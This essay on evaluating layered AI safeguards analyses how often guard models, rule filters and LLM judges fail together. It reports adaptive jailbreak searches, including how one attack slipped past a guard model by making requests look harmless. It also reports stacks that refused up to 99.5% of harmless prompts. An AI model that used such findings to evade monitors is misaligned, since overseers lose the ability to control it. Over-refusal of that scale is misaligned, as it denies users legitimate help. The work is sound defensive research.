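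Testing the layers separately also underestimated false refusals, predicting 60 per 100 harmless prompts when the assembled stack refused 83. Here the layers did interact, through the priming prompt and the aggregator. Searching cannot explain the gap, because nobody reworded the harmless prompts and the gap was the same in all three runs.

Separate tests predicted that the stack would refuse 90% of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. It refused 398 of them (99.5%). On the original 100 harmless prompts, Llama-2 alone refused half and the full stack refused all, so those prompts could not be used to compare predictions.

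Removing the guard model hardly reduced false refusals. The six-layer stack lowered attack success from 74% to 57% but raised false refusals from 8% to 82%. Few users would accept a system that declines four out of five harmless requests, though a developer who looked only at the attack results might consider the stack an improvement.

### A second kind of attack

The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the first search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried another attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompts. This attack tested a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first search. Its success rate against unprotected Vicuna was 22%, while the first search's was 74%.

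Attack success against the guard model, however, rose from 3% to 19%. The second attack achieved 55 results past the guard that the first missed, while the first achieved six that the second missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard detected the first attack's framing as an attempt to manipulate the model, whereas the second attack made the request itself look harmless.

The guard therefore helped little against the second attack. It lowered that attack's success rate only from 22% to 19%, compared with 74% to 3% for the first. The priming prompt did nothing against the first attack but cut the second attack's success rate to 7%, the lowest of any safeguard. Each safeguard faced a separate search, so small differences may reflect the prompts each search happened to find. Still, a developer who tested with only the first attack would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt,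 while one who tested with only the second might have done the reverse.

The safeguards also overlapped less under the second attack. For the 15 pairs without the guard, φ ranged from 0.033 to 0.326, well below the range for the first attack. The control fell too, to 0.296, and only one pair exceeded it, by 0.030. No pair clearly exceeded the control under either attack, but each pair's φ depended on the attack.

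### Does correlation mean anything against an intelligent adversary?

These results seem to support an objection to estimating how often safeguards fail together. Engineers can make such estimates for two pumps because the estimate doesn't change how the pumps behave. But attackers can study the estimate and adapt, and they may deliberately cause combinations of failures that were rare in testing.

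Brown and Cox (2011) made an earlier version of this argument in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who reads the ranking and chooses the one in the middle. The attacks the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker read it.

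Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without a defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for each. On a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B and the defender should concentrate on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that B will fail and the attacker will switch to A. Splitting the defence would then save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 from concentrating on B. An attacker who can try prompts on a copy of a safeguard before using them has a similar advantage.

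A small experiment suggests that two safety classifiers fail together more often when an attacker targets both rather than one. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attacks on one classifier ended with both rating the prompt as safe in 3 of 10 cases, compared with 11 of 20 for attacks on both at once. Excluding prompts that either classifier had rated safe from the start, the counts were 1 of 6 and 6 of 13. This is only weak evidence, because the two tests used different numbers of prompts and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that attackers in other research have also defeated pipelines of safeguards one stage at a time.

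Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had already answered part of the objection. An attack may be deliberate, but the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next or whether it will succeed, and probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty. They recommend dividing attacks into types and measuring the safeguards on each. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of attacks, and layers A and B miss shares aᵢ and bᵢ of that type, then

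joint miss rate = Σ wᵢ (aᵢbᵢ + covᵢ)

where covᵢ is the covariance between the two layers' difficulty functions within type i. Attackers control the shares wᵢ, but the other terms describe the safeguards.

Suppose there are two types of attack, and a stack's two layers miss attacks independently within each type. In one stack, layer A misses 1% of the first type and 50% of the second, while layer B misses 50% of the first and 1% of the second. In another stack, both layers miss 1% of the first type and 50% of the second. If the two types are equally common, every layer has the same overall miss rate of 25.5%. Attacks get past both layers of the first stack 0.5% of the time, whatever mix the attacker chooses. In the second stack, an attacker who uses only the second type gets past both layers 25% of the time. Dependence between the layers therefore matters more when the attacker can choose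 the mix.

Other risk analysts divide the problem in a similar way. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* quotes researchers who reject assigning probabilities to attackers' decisions but still want probabilities for targets' vulnerability and attackers' capabilities. For safeguards, this would mean estimating how often each kind of attack gets past every layer without predicting how often attackers will use it.

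This reply is limited because attackers can also invent types of attack that nobody has tested. Before Alotaibi and Ahmed tried their second attack, their data contained no sign that the guard model was vulnerable to it. They conclude that anyone reporting an estimate of joint failure must name the stack, the adversary and the target model. They also advise treating an estimate from a weak adversary as a best case for how much the safeguards' failures differ.

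The target model belongs on that list because a safeguard can work on one model and not on another. The aggregator cut attack success from 76% to 54% on the prompts that the search had found against unprotected Vicuna. On the prompts that a separate search had found against unprotected Llama-2, attacks succeeded 15% of the time without the aggregator and 17% with it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers similar advice about safeguards in general. It recommends stating which threat actors a claim covers and what the claim assumes. It accepts evidence from attacks on single safeguards or on all of them combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that developers need the combined test to support a claim about the whole stack.

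### How much depends on the grader

It is often unclear whether a response is harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same response to the same AI grader twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time, so they took the majority of five judgments. Two sets of such judgments on identical responses had an average φ of 0.926, compared with 0.620 between runs of the attack, so the grader was much more consistent than the attack.

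The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second AI grader rated 167 of them harmful. Most of the 240 came from successful attacks, and counting them all as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by seven to nine points for most safeguards.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses, concentrating on the difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The researcher's labels matched the grader's verdicts on 79% of a sample for which the grader's five judgments were unanimous, but on only 56% of the responses for which they were split. The researcher labelled 494 responses harmful, compared with the grader's 402. When the human labels replaced the grader's, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair without the guard exceeded it. The comparison with the control is therefore fairly robust, although it relies on one person's judgment.

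A poor choice of grader can cause much larger errors. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses to eight AI graders and got attack success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small grader found no successful attacks, even though it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the responses. Agreement was high because most responses were clear refusals. The small graders tended to label harmful answers as evasive when they were written as a story or a history lesson.

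Even without the three weakest graders, the highest success rate on the first set was about twice the lowest. Such grading errors would be especially harmful in a study of joint failure. A grader that misses harm in fictional stories would hide failures in every layer that such stories defeat, and could conceal a weakness that the whole stack shares.

### Strong safeguards are the hardest to study

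Alotaibi and Ahmed's method works only if the safeguards sometimes fail. If a layer blocks everything, its results are constant and φ is undefined. If it blocks nearly everything, a few cases can change φ completely. On Llama-2, the guard model let through about 1% of the first search's attacks, and the φ values between its repeated runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. On Vicuna, the pairs that included the guard had φ values between 0.014 and 0.110, but these low values reflect how rarely the guard failed, so they are not good evidence that its failures were independent.

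The full stack on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed take this to mean that the search found no successful attack within its budget, not that the attack success rate is zero. The guard model results on Vicuna support their caution, since a smaller search of another kind found many attacks that the larger one had missed.

Modern commercial safeguards are probably closer to this situation than to the six weak layers on Vicuna. The study tested two 2023 models with seven billion parameters each, using one set of behaviours and single-prompt attacks. It did not test long conversations, instructions hidden in documents, or the larger models and private safeguards that AI companies use today. Its φ of 0.62 is not a reliable estimate for those systems, where the most important failures may be too rare for this method to detect.

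## Do safeguards of different kinds or from different companies fail less often together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed could learn little about pairs of strong safeguards, because most of the safeguards they tested barely slowed the attack. Yang tested stronger ones, which check an AI agent's actions before they run. A rule-based filter and a language-model judge failed together about as rarely as they would if their failures were independent. Two language-model judges often missed the same actions, even when the judges came from different companies. No attacker adapted to these safeguards, so the results cover a fixed set of test cases, not the worst an adversary could do.

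### A rule filter and four judges

The test set contains 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, and a safeguard should block 560 of them. The filter, which Yang also developed, compares an action's text with 174 patterns. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each judge reads the action and answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a human. In the figures below, a referral counts as a catch unless otherwise noted.

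The filter missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both did miss. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so independence predicts that Haiku and Opus would both miss 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions). Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, Haiku missed 49% and the filter missed 12%, even though Haiku missed fewer actions than the filter overall.

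The other pairs followed the same pattern. Between the filter and each judge, φ ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. Among the six pairs of judges, φ ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, and all six correlations were significant.

Input difficulty explains some of the overlap between judges, but Yang could not determine how much. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted referrals. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled two judges at once less often than plain commands of similar difficulty, but this comparison rests on very few disguised commands that got past both judges.

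An attacker who knew the filter's patterns could write actions that match none of them. The filter would then miss every action, and if the rewritten actions were no easier for Opus to recognize than the originals, the joint miss rate of the filter and Opus would rise from 1.3% to at least 10.5%.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses a stack's joint miss rate as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate if each had the stack's typical miss rate, g. Yang defines g as the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

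equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is also 10.5%. The logarithm of 0.052 is −2.96 and the logarithm of 0.105 is −2.25, so the two judges are equivalent to 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3, independent layers. The filter and Opus are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers, slightly more than two because they shared slightly fewer misses than independence predicts.

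Two layers can score well above 1 even if one of them is useless. If the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses, the joint miss rate equals the stronger layer's miss rate, which is below g when the two rates differ. The lowest possible score, or floor, is therefore

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 for two equally good layers, but the crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, would score at least 1.87 alongside Opus even if it caught nothing that Opus missed. Real products can score exactly at the floor. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) found pairs of antivirus engines in which the weaker engine missed every file that the stronger one missed.

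For two layers with equal miss rates, Yang's measure is a rearrangement of χ̄, the measure of fading dependence that Coles, Heffernan and Tawn introduced:

equivalent layers = 2 / (1 + χ̄)

The result therefore depends on how often each layer misses. Under the t copula with ρ = 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, two layers are equivalent to 1.42 independent ones when each misses 10%, but only 1.19 when each misses 0.1%. Yang's figure of 1.3 could be too high for judges that miss far fewer actions.

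### The ceiling on φ

Unequal miss rates also limit φ, as they did for the layers that miss 1% and 10%. Putting the lower miss rate, p₁, in place of the joint miss rate in the definition of φ gives the general formula for this ceiling:

φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

GPT-5.5 missed 8 dangerous actions, while Sonnet missed 95, including 5 of those 8. Their φ is 0.15, which is more than half of 0.27, the highest value possible with such different miss counts. Yang therefore also divides each pair's φ by its maximum. The median ratio is 0.70 for pairs of judges and 0.002 for pairs that include the filter.

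### When a referral counts as a catch

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" 47 times, far more often than any other layer, so its 1.4% miss rate depends on the people who receive those referrals. If nobody reads them, the rate rises to 9.8%. The table gives the number of actions that both layers missed under each way of counting, with the floor in brackets.

| Pair | Both miss, referrals as catches | Equivalent layers | Both miss, referrals as misses | Equivalent layers |
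|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) | 7 | 2.09 (1.06) |
| Filter and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 (1.06) | 14 | 1.86 (1.01) |
| Filter and Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 (1.06) | 14 | 2.03 (1.09) |
| Filter and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 (1.36) | 10 | 1.88 (1.08) |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) | 35 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 1.28 (1.12) | 52 | 1.30 (1.09) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 (1.12) | 53 | 1.22 (1.15) |
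| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 31 | 1.34 (1.07) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 27 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 (1.41) | 32 | 1.44 (1.17) |

Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model seems better than pairing two Claude models when referrals count as catches, but about half of that advantage disappears when they count as misses. Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seems to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those catches were referrals.

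The right way to count referrals depends on whether a human reviews them, and Yang had no data on reviewers. Even with reviewers, counting every referral as a catch assumes they never approve a dangerous action.

### Why accuracy does not predict what a layer adds

Yang's extra cloud-computing rules cut the filter's misses by 20%, but the stack as a whole caught no additional cases. Most of the cases the filter newly caught came from a collection outside its usual domain, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

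The new rules also made the filter look less independent of Sonnet. In that collection, their φ rose from 0.18 to 0.27, though the same number of actions got past both. The rules had removed only misses that Sonnet did not share, so the shared misses became a larger fraction of the filter's total. A developer who chose between versions of the filter by φ alone would have picked the less accurate one, with no benefit to the stack.

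The original filter caught far more of the judges' misses than its accuracy would suggest. Counting referrals as misses, 19 dangerous actions got past all four judges, and the filter caught 17 of them. Yang also took each possible group of three judges and compared adding the filter with adding the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the filter caught 86 of the groups' misses, while the fourth judge caught 22. The filter's miss rate was 13.9%, slightly worse than the judges' average of 13.3%.

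### Is the rule filter really independent of the judges?

The filter's near-zero φ depends partly on the mix of test cases, which come from three collections. The first has 129 dangerous actions, and Yang had used it to tune the filter. The second has 344, written by the filter's developers, who sometimes added a rule when a case exposed a gap. The third has 87, in areas such as cloud computing that the standard rules were not written for. The filter missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two collections and 52.9% in the third.

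Opus, by contrast, missed only one of the 87 unfamiliar actions. Combining collections lowers φ when different layers do badly in different collections, whereas it raised φ in the insurance example because both layers did badly on the same type of attack. Yang corrected for the effect of combining collections by calculating odds ratios within them. An odds ratio of 1 means the layers' misses are independent, and a higher one means a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other more likely. The filter's odds ratios with the judges were between 1.7 and 4.0, compared with 7.5 to 43 for pairs of judges. None of the filter's odds ratios was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a moderate correlation.

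A test may find no correlation only because it has too few cases, so Yang also ran tests designed to confirm independence. Before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang decided that an odds ratio reliably between 0.5 and 2 would count as close enough to independence. None of the filter's four pairs met this standard, and three of them could not have met it even with a measured odds ratio of exactly 1.

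All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be within 0.30 of zero. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet passed it too, despite an odds ratio of 8.6. Their φ could not have exceeded 0.27, so the test had almost no chance of detecting their overlap. Yang had planned to reject the test if a clearly correlated pair passed, and therefore rejected it.

The filter also looked less independent on test cases from another team. Yang ran it and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts. When referrals count as misses, the filter missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale from the floor (0%) to full independence (100%), pairs that included the filter scored a little under 50%, while pairs of judges scored 11% to 19%. Much of the filter's overlap with the judges came from scripts that were hard for every layer.

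A poor filter would not be useful even if it failed independently of the safeguard it was paired with. On the unfamiliar actions, this filter would still let through about half of what the other safeguard missed. Yang found that, on those actions, pairing a judge with the filter was rarely better than pairing two judges.

These results compare pattern-matching rules with general-purpose chat models. They don't show whether other combinations, such as an activation classifier and an output classifier, would fail together as rarely.

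### Judges from different companies

Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested it on 431 of the dangerous actions. Its φ was between 0.27 and 0.44 with the four other judges, but only 0.06 with the filter. When referrals were counted as misses, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.26 independent layers, within the 1.22 to 1.32 range for pairs of Claude models, so using judges from different companies had no clear benefit. But all the judges used the same basic instructions, which could have made their mistakes more alike.

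The filter and the DeepSeek judge came close to the ideal pair, which would miss different dangerous actions but block the same harmless ones. Each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and both flagged 6 of the same ones (φ = 0.31). Six is too few to show that this pattern would hold in a larger sample.

### Models that change without notice

Developers who choose judges by name may not get the models they chose. Yang requested Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of test cases. For 36 of those batches, the substitution was visible only in a record field that names the model that answered. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the unfamiliar dangerous actions but 32% of those in the tuning set, so comparing Opus's results across collections partly compares two models.

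Yang had planned to analyse only the version that answered most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. Yang therefore kept both versions and also reported them separately. The filter's φ with Opus was near zero for each version.

Changing a judge model's version can greatly change how many dangerous actions it misses. Sonnet 5 missed 95, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat of the study with fixed versions. Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The dependence between layers changed much less. When referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges in the repeat were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and pairs that included the filter to 1.88 to 2.18. A joint miss rate measured with one version may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the layers are as dependent as before. A developer who used Opus 5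 and Opus 4.8 as separate judges could receive both verdicts from the same model.

### Shared errors across language models

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Being from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

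In a larger comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. It was about seven percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about eight points higher when they shared an architecture. Using models from different companies and with different architectures therefore helps somewhat, but most of the similarity remains.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it is not a conditional miss rate. Two safeguards that can only allow or block must give the same wrong answer whenever both miss an attack. The figure is evidence that models reason alike, but only indirect evidence about how often safeguards fail together.

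Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of questions, however different they are. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also takes account of the probability that each model gives to every answer.

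They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This could be partly because accurate models mostly miss hard questions, but in a preliminary analysis, mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. If the trend holds for safeguards, replacing two judges with better ones would make each one miss less often, but their remaining misses would overlap more. Both studies predate current models and used multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how large this effect would be today.

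Similarity also matters when one model judges another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher grades to models more like itself, even after the study adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that resembles the agent it checks might also approve the agent's mistakes.

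### Earlier evidence from antivirus engines

Security researchers had already studied whether products of the same kind from different companies miss the same threats. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious files collected in 2008, sending each file to the engines every day for up to 30 days. All the engines looked for signatures, which are known features of malicious software. The researchers dropped the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining products.

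None of the remaining 26 engines caught every file every day, but 25% of pairs and 52% of groups of three did. No file got past more than 14 engines on the same day, so any 15 engines would have caught everything in the test.

The engines still did not fail independently. In a longer report on the same data, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) found that using two engines instead of one cut the average miss rate about tenfold. If the engines had the same individual miss rates but failed independently, the reduction would have been more than twentyfold. Some files were hard for almost any selection of engines to detect, and the hardest still got past at least half of the ten best engines on average.

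A weak engine could be valuable when paired with a strong one, but seldom when paired with another weak one. Gashi and colleagues' earlier analysis of these files included the six worst engines. Of the 15 pairs among those six, 14 still missed more than 10% of the malware. Of the 84 pairs that combined one of the six with a strong engine, 11 caught all of the malware, which no strong engine did alone.

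*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test with 922 files from 2012 and found a smaller benefit. The study tested 42 engines and kept the best 35. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of groups of three caught every file, and at least one file got past 31 engines. A buyer who used the 2008 data to choose 15 engines could have been unprotected against that file.

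Engines also stopped detecting files they had previously caught, probably because of updates. One engine in the 2008 data stopped detecting 586 of the 1,599 files, and one in the 2012 data stopped detecting 139 of 922. Some vendors may have removed signatures that caused false alarms. Neither set of tests included harmless files, so the researchers could not measure how many more false alarms a user would face with 15 engines than with one.

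## Can the correlations between pairs show how often every layer fails?

Pairwise correlations cannot show how often every layer fails if a stack has three or more layers. Researchers usually report how often pairs of safeguards fail together, as Yang did for ten pairs. These figures put limits on how often a whole stack could fail, but two stacks whose layers have the same miss rates and the same correlation between every pair can still have very different joint miss rates.

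### Why three layers differ from two

For two layers, φ and the two miss rates determine the joint miss rate exactly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. Its results show why φ alone is not enough. With one type of activation probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

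With three layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three fail. Suppose each layer misses half of all harmful prompts and every pair is independent, so any two layers both miss a quarter of the prompts. The table gives three stacks that fit this description.

| Layers that miss the prompt | Stack A | Stack B | Stack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only layer 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
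| Only layer 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only layer 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In stack A, layer 3 misses a prompt only when exactly one of the other layers misses it, so no prompt gets past all three. In stack C, layer 3 misses a prompt when the other two both miss it or both catch it, so a quarter of all prompts get past all three. The layers are fully independent only in stack B. A tester who examined the layers in pairs would get the same results for all three stacks.

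The share of prompts that all three layers miss, t, can take any value from 0 to 1/4. Each pair jointly misses 1/4 of prompts, so it misses 1/4 − t that the third layer catches. Each layer misses 1/2 of prompts, so the share that it alone misses is 1/2 − 2(1/4 − t) − t = t. All three layers catch the remaining 1/4 − t. None of these shares is negative as long as t is between 0 and 1/4.

The same problem arises at lower miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of prompts and φ is 0.4 for every pair, any two layers both miss 4.6% of prompts. The share that all three miss could be as low as zero or as high as 4.6%.

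### Prompts that defeat every layer

The common-shock model is a simple way to represent a weakness that a whole stack shares. With probability π, a prompt defeats every layer, perhaps because it uses a code that none of them can read. Otherwise, each of the m layers misses it independently with probability a. This gives:

joint miss rate = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As developers add layers, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the joint miss rate never falls below π.

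Suppose π is 1% and each layer misses 9.1% of the other prompts, for a total miss rate of 10%. Any two layers then both miss 1.8% of prompts, and φ is only 0.09. An analyst who knew these figures but not the cause might fit a one-factor Gaussian copula, the kind Vasicek used for loans. The table compares the predictions of this copula, and of a Clayton copula fitted to the same pairs, with the true rates.

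| Number of layers | True joint miss rate | Gaussian prediction | Clayton prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.07% | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.062% | 0.058% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.0024% | 0.0019% |

All three models agree on pairs, but at ten layers the true rate is about 400 times the Gaussian prediction. In the Gaussian model, each layer has some chance of catching even a very difficult prompt, so with enough layers one will probably catch it. In the common-shock model, 1% of prompts have no chance of being caught. An attacker who discovered what those prompts had in common could use only prompts of that kind and succeed every time, however many layers the stack had.

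Reliability engineers have long used a similar idea, Fleming's beta-factor model, which divides a component's failure rate into independent failures and shared events that disable the whole group. The beta factor is the shared fraction. In the example, the shared weakness accounts for one percentage point of each layer's 10% miss rate, so the beta factor is 10%. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default for common-cause failure in industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508.

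### A test on 67 language models

In June 2026 Chen reported evidence of such a shared weakness in language models. Chen gave 330 questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 to 67 models from 21 providers. The grading program marked all 67 models wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. A one-factor Gaussian model fitted to the pairs of models predicted 2.1%. A full Gaussian copula, with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula predicted 2.6%.

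However, the 17 shared failures were not real. *CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen's web page about the study, reports in a September correction that 16 came from grading defects and one from a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "864 inches²", were in a form that no response could match. After the correction, at least one model was right on every question, and the best model alone scored 98.8%.

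The faulty grading had acted as a common shock, since a bad reference answer causes every model to be marked wrong, and it produced the pattern that the theory predicts. Chen compared the measured rate with the one-factor prediction for random groups of models. Pairs showed no gap because the Gaussian model had been fitted to them. The gap grew with group size, reaching a factor of 2.5 (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4) for all 67 models. The interval accounts for chance in which questions the test includes, but not for mistakes in the answer key. Chen now says that the pattern can show that a common cause exists but not what it is, and that researchers have to read the questions every model got wrong.

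The audit also removed the shared failures Chen had found on other tests. Under the original grading, every model had failed the same 13 of 298 harder mathematics questions and the same 5 of 63 programming problems. The programming failures disappeared once the checkers accepted every correct output. Only one apparent shared failure remained, among 124 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, and human or AI raters who reviewed that question without seeing the results considered it ambiguous.

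Chen had also concluded that the format of a question affects how often every model fails. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%). But most of those 10 questions could not be answered without their options. Chen later repeated the comparison with 54 questions that made sense in both formats, and at least one model got each question right in both. Under the strictest grading rule, which accepted an answer only if all five AI judges approved it, every model failed on four questions.

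These corrected results include no shared failures in 330 questions, but the true rate could still be about 1%. That would matter greatly to a company whose safeguards handle millions of prompts.

### Which correlation does a copula need?

An early version of Chen's analysis found a 32-fold gap instead of a 2.5-fold one because it used the wrong kind of correlation.

The parameter ρ of a Gaussian copula applies to the layers' underlying scores, whereas φ applies to their yes-or-no results and is usually closer to zero. For example, when ρ = 0.5, φ is about 0.25 if each layer misses 10% of prompts, 0.12 if each misses 1%, and 0.05 if each misses 0.1%.

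Analysts can instead estimate the tetrachoric correlation, which is the ρ that would produce the observed yes-or-no results. For two layers, the method is:

1. Find the threshold on a standard normal scale that gives each layer its measured miss rate.
2. Find the value of ρ at which the Gaussian copula, cut at those thresholds, gives the measured joint miss rate.

In the common-shock example, φ is 0.09 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.22. An analyst who set ρ to 0.09 would predict that two layers both miss 1.3% of prompts, but the measured rate is 1.8%. Analysts can easily catch this error because a correctly fitted copula must reproduce the joint miss rates of the pairs used to fit it.

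In Chen's mathematics data, as originally graded, the average ordinary correlation was 0.53 and the average tetrachoric correlation was 0.78. Using 0.53 as ρ in a Gaussian model gave a predicted joint failure rate of 0.16%, while the correct calculation gave 2.1%. The measured rate was 5.2%, which is 32 times the first prediction and 2.5 times the second. Correcting the grading removed the joint failures altogether.

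### Tail dependence or a block of shared failures?

Chen argued that pair-based estimates fail badly for large groups because every model fails on the same block of inputs, rather than because of tail dependence as such. In simulations of 53 models, the joint failure rate was four times the Gaussian estimate under a Clayton copula with strong tail dependence (λ = 0.71). It was more than ten million times the Gaussian estimate under a common-shock model in which every model failed on the same 5% of questions. Chen calibrated these simulations with ordinary correlations, which exaggerates such gaps.

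The argument doesn't depend on those figures or on the mathematics questions. In the common-shock example, the Clayton copula has tail dependence but predicts the result for ten layers no better than the Gaussian copula does. The coefficient λ describes what happens when two layers become stricter, while π describes what happens when developers add layers. A positive λ for every pair does not mean there are prompts no layer can catch.

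The difference matters less for stacks with only a few layers. Suppose the hardest 1% of prompts got past each layer 95% of the time instead of always. All five layers of a five-layer stack would still miss 77% of those prompts, so the joint miss rate would be at least 0.77%. Tests of such a stack could hardly distinguish this from a true common shock, and an attacker would benefit almost as much.

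### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average φ between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

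effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

For k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Averaging nine correlated votes reduces random variation only as much as averaging about two independent ones. If the average φ stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the figure from 2.18 to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93.

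All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The number of effective votes depends only on the average correlation between pairs, so it cannot be used to calculate how often all the judges fail together. Yang's measure uses the joint failure rate and finds that the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers.

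A one-factor Gaussian model predicts the joint failures well in this case. Given the judges' average error rate and average φ, which correspond to a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.59, it predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 50 items and all nine would be right on about 283. They were all right on 290. Pairwise correlations can therefore give a good estimate when a simple model happens to fit. The result is less reassuring for rare failures, because a common shock affecting 1% of items would have added at most ten joint errors, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

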